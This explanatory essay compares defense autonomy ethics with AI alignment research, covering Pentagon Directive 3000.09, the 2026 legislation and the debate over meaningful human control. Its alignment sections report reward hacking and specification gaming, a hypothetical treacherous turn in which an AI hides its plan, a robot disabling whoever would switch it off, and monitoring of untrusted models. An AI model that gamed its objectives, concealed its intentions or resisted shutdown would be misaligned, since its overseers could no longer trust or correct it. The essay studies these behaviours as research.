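# Why defense autonomy ethics and AI alignment research rarely cite each other

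## The two research communities and the question about them

Researchers in defense autonomy ethics and AI alignment both study machines that act on their own and how to keep them acting as people intend. Defense autonomy ethics developed around weapons, robots and military policy, and its researchers ask how far a drone or missile may act without a person and who is responsible for the result. Alignment research began with the prospect of very capable general AI. Alignment researchers ask how to build a system that pursues what its developers and users intend, even after it becomes better than them at most things.

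The two problems differ but overlap a good deal. People in both fields worry about a machine that follows an instruction too literally, about operators who trust it too readily, and about whether anyone could stop it in time. Despite this overlap, the two fields rarely cite each other. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out much of the agenda that alignment researchers have followed since. Judging by the titles, only one of its 170 references, an open letter, is about weapons.

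Some alignment research does cite work on autonomous weapons. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long research agenda, cites a 2016 paper on the operational risk of these weapons and a 2016 briefing paper on meaningful human control, the standard under which people must understand, direct and answer for what a weapon does. The briefing paper was written for experts meeting at the United Nations. Eight years later, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), a position paper by machine-learning researchers, still placed the ethics of meaningful human control among the topics "of future debate" in their own community.

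### The defense side

People from many fields work on defense autonomy ethics. Some are officials who write weapons policy, above all in the US Department of Defense, whose directive on autonomy in weapons dates from 2012. Others are engineers who do test and evaluation, the formal process by which a military establishes that a system works and is safe. The group also includes military ethicists and lawyers, arms-control campaigners, robotics researchers, and specialists in human factors, who study how people perform and fail when they work with machines. Most of them focus on autonomous weapon systems, which US policy defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

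The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, drew a mixed group to a listening session at Carnegie Mellon University while it was drafting principles for the ethical use of AI. Participants included the university's vice president for research, a Google vice president, a Caltech professor of control theory and Missy Cummings, who directed the Humans and Autonomy Lab at Duke University. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an alignment paper on how writing about AI affects the models that learn from it, reprints a news report of the session, but as a sample document from a training corpus rather than as a source for the Board's ideas about control.

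Some people on the defense side want better weapons on ethical grounds. Their argument in the news report is that AI should reduce civilian deaths. Before a remotely triggered explosive goes off, sensors could check that the person near it is adult-sized or armed. Sensors on a missile could check whether the people aboard an aircraft are civilians. Others want a ban. The open letter that Amodei and colleagues cite, written by AI and robotics researchers in 2015, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control and gathered more than 20,000 signatures. Still others dislike the weapons but expect to need them. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* warns about these weapons but concedes that building fully autonomous ones as a deterrent, on the nuclear model, "may pragmatically become a necessity".

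People on the defense side do not share a goal. Testers try to make autonomous weapons reliable, while a treaty campaigner may well think reliable weapons are worse than unreliable ones because armies would buy more of them. General claims about what the defense side believes are therefore usually wrong about some of the people in it.

### The alignment side, from 1960 to 2026

The worry behind alignment research is older than the field. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that anyone using a machine they cannot effectively interrupt needs to be certain that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". A few years later the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. He added that the first of them would be the last invention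 people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) classes nearly everything before 2000 as speculation and dates the formal work from the following decade, when researchers began to model AI systems as rational agents that maximize expected value.

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, initially to build a safe advanced AI. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) is an early statement of the danger of badly specified goals. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky explained that he cited so little because, as far as he could discern, there were no major works to cite. He meant works on global catastrophe from AI, and he was probably right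 about those. Research on how people supervise automated machinery was decades old by then, but it dealt with cockpits and control rooms.

Yudkowsky distinguished two ways an attempt to build a friendly AI can fail. Philosophical failure is trying to build the wrong thing, so that even success helps nobody. Technical failure is building something that does not work the way its makers think it does. He illustrated the danger of learning from examples with a story about the US Army, which the post *Machine learning and unintended consequences* later quoted. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, until it sorted them all correctly. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish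 the weather. The story may be apocryphal, but it is an early appearance of the military in the alignment literature, and in it the military's testers find the fault.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his example, an AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only in roughly the intended way, by giving helpful answers and earning money, and every gain in capability makes the sponsor happier. Once it is capable enough, it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would meet the goal more fully. It may also decide to conceal the plan until nobody can stop it. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. The AI's earlier good behavior gives engineers little evidence about whether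 one is coming.

The same passage uses military robots in a way that a defense ethicist would find strange. Bostrom imagines years of gradual progress in which a drone occasionally fires at innocent civilians, engineers improve the targeting, collateral damage falls, and people conclude that the smarter the AI, the safer it is. In the argument from the Carnegie Mellon session, reducing collateral damage is the purpose of the work, but Bostrom worries that people will draw the wrong lesson from that success, because the rule stops holding once systems are strong.

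Neural networks improved quickly from 2012, giving alignment researchers systems to experiment on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out of this period. Its six authors, including Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, set superintelligence aside because they thought discussion of extreme scenarios tends to lack precision. The paper focuses on accidents, in which a designer has an objective in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker (a negative side effect) or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It cannot ask the staff about every object it might throw away, so it has to behave well with only a few answers (scalable oversight). It should not try a wet mop on an electrical outlet while learning, and the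 habits it picks up in the office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

A military tester would recognize most of that list, but Amodei and colleagues named no military program when they discussed related efforts. They named the futurists and the engineers who had formally verified the US aircraft collision avoidance system. The paper mentions the open letter on weapons twice, once in an opening list of public concerns and once under "Abuse", the heading for people who turn AI systems against others. It treats weapons as a bad use of AI, and nothing in it suggests that people who work on weapons might have met the same accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five problems with real cases to find out what the definitions leave out in practice.

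Reward hacking is now also called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. Turning the block upside down also raises that face and is easier than stacking, so the arm flipped the block over and collected the reward. The learning algorithm worked correctly, and the fault was in the reward. The problem can therefore grow as algorithms improve, since a weaker algorithm might never have found the trick. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 such cases by 2020.

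When a goal is hard to write down, a system can be trained from human judgments of its results instead. Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and several colleagues demonstrated this method, called training from human feedback, in 2017. People compare attempts and pick the better one, a separate model learns to predict their judgments, and the system then trains with those predictions as its reward. Developers later applied the method to language models, and it became a standard step in making chat assistants. But it can reward behavior that only looks right to the person judging it. In one of the early experiments, the researchers wanted a simulated hand to grasp an object. Even with a human in the loop throughout, the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the person judging it.

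Burden and colleagues write, in terms a defense reader would know, that keeping a human in the loop does not straightforwardly work if the system acts too fast, or in ways too advanced, for a person to give accurate feedback in time. Several proposals try to address this problem. In iterated amplification, people break a task into pieces small enough to judge, train AI systems on the pieces and then combine them. In debate, two models argue against each other and a person decides which has the better case. Other researchers work on corrigibility, the property of a system that accepts correction and shutdown.

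By 2025 the large AI companies had their own programs. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, and they see no fundamental obstacle to AI surpassing human ability. They therefore plan to use AI to help humans oversee sufficiently powerful systems. Their defense has two layers. The first is to train the model not to pursue the wrong goals. The second, in case training fails, is to use monitoring and access controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider, an approach they took largely from computer security. So alignment researchers do borrow from other fields when they see something useful there.

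In the DeepMind plan, Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment, in which a system knowingly (in a very broad sense) causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, in which the system does not know that harm will follow. Their example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. They leave mistakes out of the plan because, they argue, standard safety engineering such as testing already reduces these risks, and mistakes are much less likely than misalignment or deliberate misuse to cause significant harm to humanity, the scale of harm that concerns them. A targeting system that misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier would normally count as a mistake, so a large part of what military testers do every day falls outside a leading alignment program.

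Research from 2026 has also moved to an earlier stage of model development. *Alignment Pretraining* claims in its full title that discourse about AI causes "self-fulfilling (mis)alignment", meaning that what people write about AI systems, once it enters the training data, helps determine how the systems behave.

Alignment researchers now work largely among machine-learning researchers, who tend to be wary of the military. The survey *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organization decided to work on such weapons. Respondents placed relatively low trust in the militaries of the countries where they did research, whereas the American public rated the US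 military among the most trustworthy actors. The survey covered machine-learning researchers in general, so it is only indirect evidence about the alignment community.

### Ward's post of 2020

Francis Rhys Ward noticed a similar gap early, in *A tale of two research communities* (2020). He wrote it for the University of York's website after working at the university's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, shortly before starting a doctorate at Imperial College London. He observed that two groups worked on what they called AI safety but meant different things by the term. Safety engineers had a long history with real autonomous systems. They set safety requirements, then generate evidence from testing, verification and expert knowledge that the system meets them. The newer group, which Ward called the longtermist community, was concerned with AI smarter than people. Its key question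 was how to get machines to want to do what people want them to do. Ward illustrated this with Stuart Russell's example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has a reason to disable anyone who tries to switch it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off.

Ward thought each group had something to gain. Safety engineers might come to appreciate the challenges of more general AI, and their methods might help meet them. He pointed to a scheme from DeepMind researchers as a step in that direction. It sorts safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance, where assurance means monitoring and controlling a system in operation.

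The divide he described differs slightly from the one between alignment and defense. His safety engineers deal with driverless vehicles, flight assistance and robots that work beside people, and the post does not discuss weapons. But one of the programs he lists, Assured Autonomy, belongs to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, so the memberships overlap. The post is one well-placed person's impression, not a count. Roytburg and Miller (2025) have since counted collaborations across a neighboring divide in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, and found that more than 80% stay within either AI safety or AI ethics.

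### What a citation can show

A citation shows that an author knew of a work and had some reason to name it, but not that the work influenced the author. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of papers on AI ethics and AI safety, finds that authors who mention the other field usually do so in passing, to reinforce their own argument. A simple count would record those mentions as contact. A missing citation is harder to interpret. The author may never have heard of the work, or may have known it and judged it irrelevant, as Shah and colleagues did with mistakes. Citation habits also differ by genre. A Pentagon directive refers mainly to laws and other directives, regardless of who influenced it. Many alignment researchers publish on preprint servers or the web forum LessWrong, as the news site Transformer describes in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, so a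 count confined to journals would miss much of what they write and whom they cite. The same article reports a complaint from language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, tend to "rediscover" existing methods. A missing citation is most informative when a second group independently reaches the same finding as an earlier one, because researchers who worked to reach a finding can hardly have thought it irrelevant.

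## The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

The main US rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, an internal order that binds the armed services, the combatant commands and the Pentagon's agencies. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) took effect in November 2012, and a longer version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced it in January 2023. A deputy secretary of defense approved each version, so the Pentagon can change these rules without congressional approval.

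All seven references in the 2012 directive are to other Pentagon directives and instructions, as is usual in such documents. But the directive was meant to prevent "unintended engagements", a danger close to the one in the alignment literature. The term covers the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, as well as collateral damage beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow.

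### What the directive requires

A weapon counts as autonomous if it selects its own targets once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may still do other things by itself, such as finding and tracking possible targets, ranking them, choosing when to fire and steering itself to impact. Even a missile that finds its target after launch can be semi-autonomous, if the crew fire it so that the intended target is the only one its seeker is likely to detect.

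The Department of Defense calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if an operator watches it and can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Most other people would call this operator a human "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", but neither phrase appears in the directive. A supervised weapon still counts as autonomous.

The central rule is that commanders and operators of either kind of weapon must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the rule does not require a person to approve each shot.

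The design rules are more concrete. A weapon must work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. It must complete its engagements within a time and a geographic area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and switch its functions on and off. Engineers must also reduce the probability and consequences of failures to acceptable levels. According to a note in the 2023 text, this does not mean eliminating risk by "never engaging targets".

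The directive defines failure to include any inability of a system to perform as intended or designed. It lists causes including human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys, hacking and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Most of these are enemy actions or problems that can arise even when the design is sound. The definition is broad enough to cover specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of a badly written objective, but the list does not name it.

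The rules exclude several kinds of system, including mines, unarmed vehicles and cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them. The 2023 text also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it would not normally cover a language model that helps a headquarters plan an operation. This exclusion matters for the general-purpose models involved in the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic.

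The 2023 text adds five ethical principles for weapons that use AI. The Defense Innovation Board held its Carnegie Mellon session as part of drafting these principles, and the secretary of defense adopted them in February 2020. The first four require personnel to remain responsible for AI systems, take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias, understand the technology well enough to audit it, and test each system within "explicit, well-defined uses". That last requirement suits a missile better than a chatbot, which has no short list of uses to test. The fifth principle, "governable", includes "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", which is close to what alignment researchers call corrigibility.

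### An imagined drone under review

Suppose the Army wants a small loitering drone, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack. A soldier marks a box on a map, ten kilometers on a side, and launches the drone. For up to forty minutes, it compares the vehicles below with stored patterns of one model of enemy air-defense vehicle, then picks a match and dives into it without anyone approving the choice.

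Officials first have to decide whether this drone is autonomous. Under the directive it is, because the soldier chose only a type of target. The directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group" that an operator can select, but not a particular model of tank. If the soldier had seen a column of six vehicles and sent the drone against that column, the drone could have chosen which of the six to hit and still been semi-autonomous, even though the two flights might look identical from the ground.

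Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. Supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at equipment. Similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels are also exempt, as are those that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming. The Army's drone fits none of these exemptions because it seeks out targets and attacks them with explosives. A video link and an abort button would make it operator-supervised, but it would still need the review. If the Army is unsure, it can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which includes officials from the Pentagon's policy, engineering, acquisition, legal and testing offices and from the Joint Staff.

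Before formal development begins, the Army must get approval for the drone from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The three officials have seven points to verify.

The reviewers first check that the design allows for human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes". For this drone, that might mean choosing the box, the hour and the type of vehicle after someone has checked the area for civilians. The drone must also stay within its limits. If the wind carries it out of the box, it has to break off or contact the soldier, and without a radio link it can only break off. The reviewers then look at the risk to anything that is not a target, such as a bus that stops beside an air-defense vehicle. They check that the design minimizes failures, including those that tampering or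 hacking could cause, and that the test plans include enemy countermeasures, perhaps a tractor disguised with a plywood shell. Finally, they need a plan for meeting the ethical principles and a preliminary legal review.

Development and testing follow. Testers have to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior" and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the drone's algorithms on new data.

The drone needs approval again before the Army can field it. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary as a reviewer, and plans are no longer enough. The Army must have demonstrated that the drone, its controls and its training program allow soldiers to exercise appropriate judgment, and that it can reprogram the drone fast enough to correct unintended behavior that turns up later. It also needs a finished legal review and a way to monitor changes in the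 drone's surroundings, data and use that could lead to failures. If the reviewers refuse, the directive's flow chart ends at "Do not develop or field the system."

A weapon must be reviewed again if it changes enough to fall outside its earlier approval. If the Army retrained the drone a year later to hunt supply trucks in towns, for example, its algorithm, targets and environment would all change, and it might have to go through both reviews again. After smaller software changes, testers check that the critical safety features still work. When the military need is urgent, any one of the senior reviewers may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review.

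This process is demanding on paper, but outsiders can't tell how demanding it is in practice because they don't know whether any weapon has been through it. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, quoted by Human Rights Watch (2023), found that no weapon system was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners and others asked about this at a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. The military may have built no weapon that needed the review, or it may have kept the reviews secret.

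### What changed in 2023

The Pentagon made only administrative edits to the directive in 2017. Paul Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, calls the reissue the first major policy update since 2012. The department played down the change. Its news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), said the core remained the same and attributed the update to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment.

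| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | To give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Military reviewer | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those defending crewed bases and platforms, if they do not select humans as targets | Those firing only at equipment, now including weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
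| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses its link | Must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No exception for the legal review |

The imagined drone would also have needed senior review under the 2012 rules, but the reviewers' list did not yet include the geographic area, the risk to things that are not targets, monitoring after fielding, or how quickly the weapon could be reprogrammed. These additions make the review stricter for a weapon that learns from data, since its behavior can change with its surroundings or its software. The new wording, "sufficient confidence", is a fairer description of what testing can achieve than "ensure", though it sounds weaker.

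Two of the deletions matter less than they seem to. The waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review from what can be waived, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct one for every such weapon. The other deleted rule required engineers to design semi-autonomous drones so that they would not start choosing targets after losing contact. Under the 2023 text, a drone with a mode intended for autonomous use is no longer exempt as semi-autonomous, so deliberately designing one to choose targets after losing contact would normally trigger a review. If a drone did so by accident, the general rules on failures would apply, but they offer weaker protection than a rule written for the case.

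Experts and advocates who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) mostly found the new version useful. It had grown from 15 pages to 24, and the flow chart and working group had turned a vague review process into one a program office could follow. They also pointed out that it placed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch noticed this too and called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

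### A flexible standard or a vague one

Much of the disagreement is about the word "appropriate". Its defenders can point out that some weapons leave people much less time to decide than others. A ship's crew may have seconds to respond to a salvo of missiles, and requiring a person to approve every shot could get them killed. A soldier with a loitering drone has time to study the area before launch and, if there is a radio link, to look at the target before the drone dives. A single fixed rule would be too strict for the ship or too loose for the drone. A flexible standard lets reviewers require more human involvement where there is time for it.

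Critics answer that nobody can fail an undefined standard. Many of them prefer "meaningful human control," which sets out more of what people must understand and be able to do. The reviewers also work for the department that wants the weapon, which gives them a reason to read "appropriate" generously. People also disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, a problem that Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) proposes to address by updating the existing definitions.

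Flexibility would be easier to defend if the decisions were public. Courts can work with loose standards such as "reasonable care" because they publish their reasons, which make the phrase's meaning clearer over many cases. The Pentagon does not discuss individual weapons, so outsiders cannot learn what reviewers have accepted as appropriate or whether they have ever rejected a weapon. The more specific rules on time, area and ending an engagement would constrain designers even without the sentence about human judgment.

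### Congress and the Pentagon in 2026

The 2023 directive was still in force in the summer of 2026, and there is no sign that the Pentagon has revised or replaced it since. Meanwhile, pressure to field autonomous systems has grown. In June, President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026). By the start of July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to create a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, according to Williams in *Under new management* (2026).

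Congress, meanwhile, was considering whether to turn parts of the directive into law through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual bill that sets military policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a text that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to specify what it requires. Human operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons and intervene or stop them, with fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would maintain a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and the senior review would become a legal requirement.

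Nobody can supervise the imagined drone or call it off once it has flown out of radio range. The directive allows this, provided the drone stops by itself at its limits, but a strict reading of the Senate text might not. If the drone hit a tractor, investigators could use the target-selection records to find out what it had mistaken the tractor for, and engineers on other programs could read about the case in the repository.

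The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its text mostly follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft. The text would forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

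The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version of the bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong rules on military AI in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8 and provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually means the two chambers have negotiated. Its part on research and testing does not make clear whether the Senate committee's rules on autonomy were kept, and none of those rules had become law by that date.

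The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds. Under the directive, this office oversees the standards for realistic testing, judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and approves the test plans of major programs. The Senate text would also rely on the office to establish that weapons work as anticipated against an adaptive enemy. If Congress accepted both the cut and the Senate rules, the office would have more work and a third of its current funding. The December bill's section on the office covers its deputy directors and annual reports, not its budget.

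On September 30, Hegseth announced a larger reorganization, a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. The memo, dated November 30, sets deadlines of January 7, 2027 for sending Trump a choice of commander and October 1, 2027 for an initial operating capability. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not pass legislation.

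The directive would apply to the new command like any other, so its commander could use autonomous weapons only in the ways reviewers had approved. But Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and the Pentagon plans to talk to Congress about acquisition powers for it. If the command developed its own drones, it would prepare weapons for review as well as use them. The directive already gives Special Operations Command the same design and testing duties as the armed services, and the Pentagon would probably need to add the new command to that provision. The memo's mission statement is about building unmanned systems quickly and cheaply, and does not mention human judgment.

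The most prominent statement on human control in 2026 came from the November summit in Shenzhen between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Two months before the summit, their governments had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

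Bessent described the agreement in two inconsistent ways. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would probably rule out the imagined drone, because it chooses its vehicle with nobody involved at that moment. The second would allow a general to order an offensive and send a thousand such drones into it. The second version is therefore looser than the directive, which applies to the design of every autonomous weapon, however minor the operation. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

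## Robot ethics, human control and the IEEE guidelines

Bessent included a human in military decisions in both of his versions of the Shenzhen agreement, but he did not explain the human's role. Many philosophers who write about armed robots would say the human is there because someone has to be responsible. A court may have nobody to try if a machine shoots prisoners without a human decision, whereas it can try a soldier who does the same.

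### Who answers for a machine's crime

The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about learning machines in general. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, applied it to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the AI has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would tie up too many troops. If a human pilot did the same, it would be a war crime.

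Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the officer who sent the aircraft or the machine itself could be blamed for the killing. If the programmers warned the military that the system could attack the wrong people, the military accepted that risk. The more the system learns and decides for itself, the less its programmers could have predicted what it would do. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. The officer did not order the killing, and if the machine chooses its own targets, the officer's orders did not determine who would die. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong.

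The argument soon became a standard starting point. A University of Zurich report on autonomous robots (UZH Digital Society Initiative, 2017) discusses the responsibility gap before any other ethical problem.

The main reply is that armies already know how to share out responsibility. Marcus Schulzke made this case in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013). In a chain of command, superiors limit what their subordinates may do and answer for the limits they set. Schulzke argued that if a military uses autonomous weapons inside that hierarchy, the makers, the officers and the civilians above them can each answer for their own part. An officer who releases a weapon known to misread signs of surrender is to blame for releasing it, even without knowing whom it would hit. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller went further in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They argued that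 the crucial question is whether the weapons spread the risks of war fairly, rather than who is responsible, and they thought that some would spread them fairly.

Both replies work best when someone can estimate the risk in advance. Testers can measure how often a drone mistakes a tractor for an air-defense vehicle, and an officer can decide whether that rate is acceptable. Nobody could have measured how often Sparrow's aircraft would decide that prisoners were too great a burden. His argument is therefore weaker against the weapons militaries buy now than against a machine that makes plans its designers did not foresee, the kind that worries alignment researchers.

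### Tracking and tracing

If the danger is that nobody is responsible, one remedy is to require enough human control to make somebody responsible. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Diplomats quickly adopted it without a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

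The two philosophers, who work at Delft University of Technology, borrowed from the literature on free will. On one account of responsibility, people control what they do if the process that produces their actions responds to reasons. A driver who would brake for a child is in control of the car even on a day when no child runs out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea from one person's mind to a whole arrangement of people and machines, and they set two conditions for control:

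- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It is possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, and to see that others may rightly hold them to account for it.

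Drunk driving shows why tracing can extend to earlier choices. The driver may be unable to respond to anything at the moment of the crash, but is to blame for choosing to drink beforehand.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a weapon that flies on its own might meet both. A soldier who has one second to approve a shot and doesn't know what the software has matched is in the loop but has little control in this sense.

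The Army's imagined loitering drone can serve as a test. A soldier draws the box over farmland because an intelligence officer reports that the farms are empty. Thirty-one minutes after launch, the drone finds an abandoned air-defense vehicle of the right type in a farmyard. Two medics are treating a wounded man beside it. The drone dives and kills the medics and the wounded man.

The strike fails the tracking condition. The people who built and launched the drone had a reason to destroy the vehicle and a reason to spare the medics and the wounded man, whom the law of war protects. The drone could respond only to the first reason, because its software compares the shapes of vehicles and has no category for a man on a stretcher. The software had no fault, and the drone hit the correct type of vehicle.

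The Army could repair tracking by giving the drone better sensors. It could also fly the drone for five minutes instead of forty, over ground that someone has just watched, so that facts the drone cannot detect are unlikely to come up. Limits that people set before launch are part of the arrangement and count toward control. Militaries already rely on such limits. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), they use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. But the ICRC also warns of a recent trend toward loosening the limits on where, and against what, militaries may use these weapons. With fewer limits, the weapon itself has to recognize more of the relevant facts.

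Whether the strike meets the tracing condition depends on what people knew. The soldier meets it if training covered the drone's inability to detect people near a vehicle and the soldier understood that choosing the box meant answering for the result. If the instructors said only that the drone finds air-defense vehicles, investigators have to look at the people who built and approved it. The engineers knew what the software did not detect, but perhaps not where the Army would fly the drone. The officials who approved it had seen the test results and could have restricted it to empty ground. One of these people may meet the condition. But if each person knew only a part, and nobody was in a position to put the parts together, the strike fails the condition even if the Army has signed approvals on file. Sparrow's gap can therefore occur without advanced AI.

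A harder problem for the theory is deciding whose reasons count. A weapon could closely track the reasons of a commander who wants to terrorize a town. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven exclude such reasons by limiting the condition to relevant moral reasons, but designers still have to work out which reasons are relevant and how a machine could respond to them. Other researchers have since tried to turn the two conditions into properties that engineers could design for.

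Tracking is close to what alignment researchers want, and it involves the same difficulty of expressing intentions in a form a machine can use. Tracing addresses a lawyer's concern, which is who is responsible when a system behaves badly. It has no obvious counterpart in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* or the DeepMind plan, which are about how to make a system behave well.

### Control or command

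Some defense researchers think "control" is the wrong word for weapons that act much faster than people, or that wait for weeks before acting. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the Australian researcher Kate Devitt proposes "command" instead. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander would draw up a similar "advance control directive" for a weapon, with time to think and take advice, and would be responsible when the weapon later acted on it. Officers already direct troops in roughly this way, setting a goal and some limits without directing each shot.

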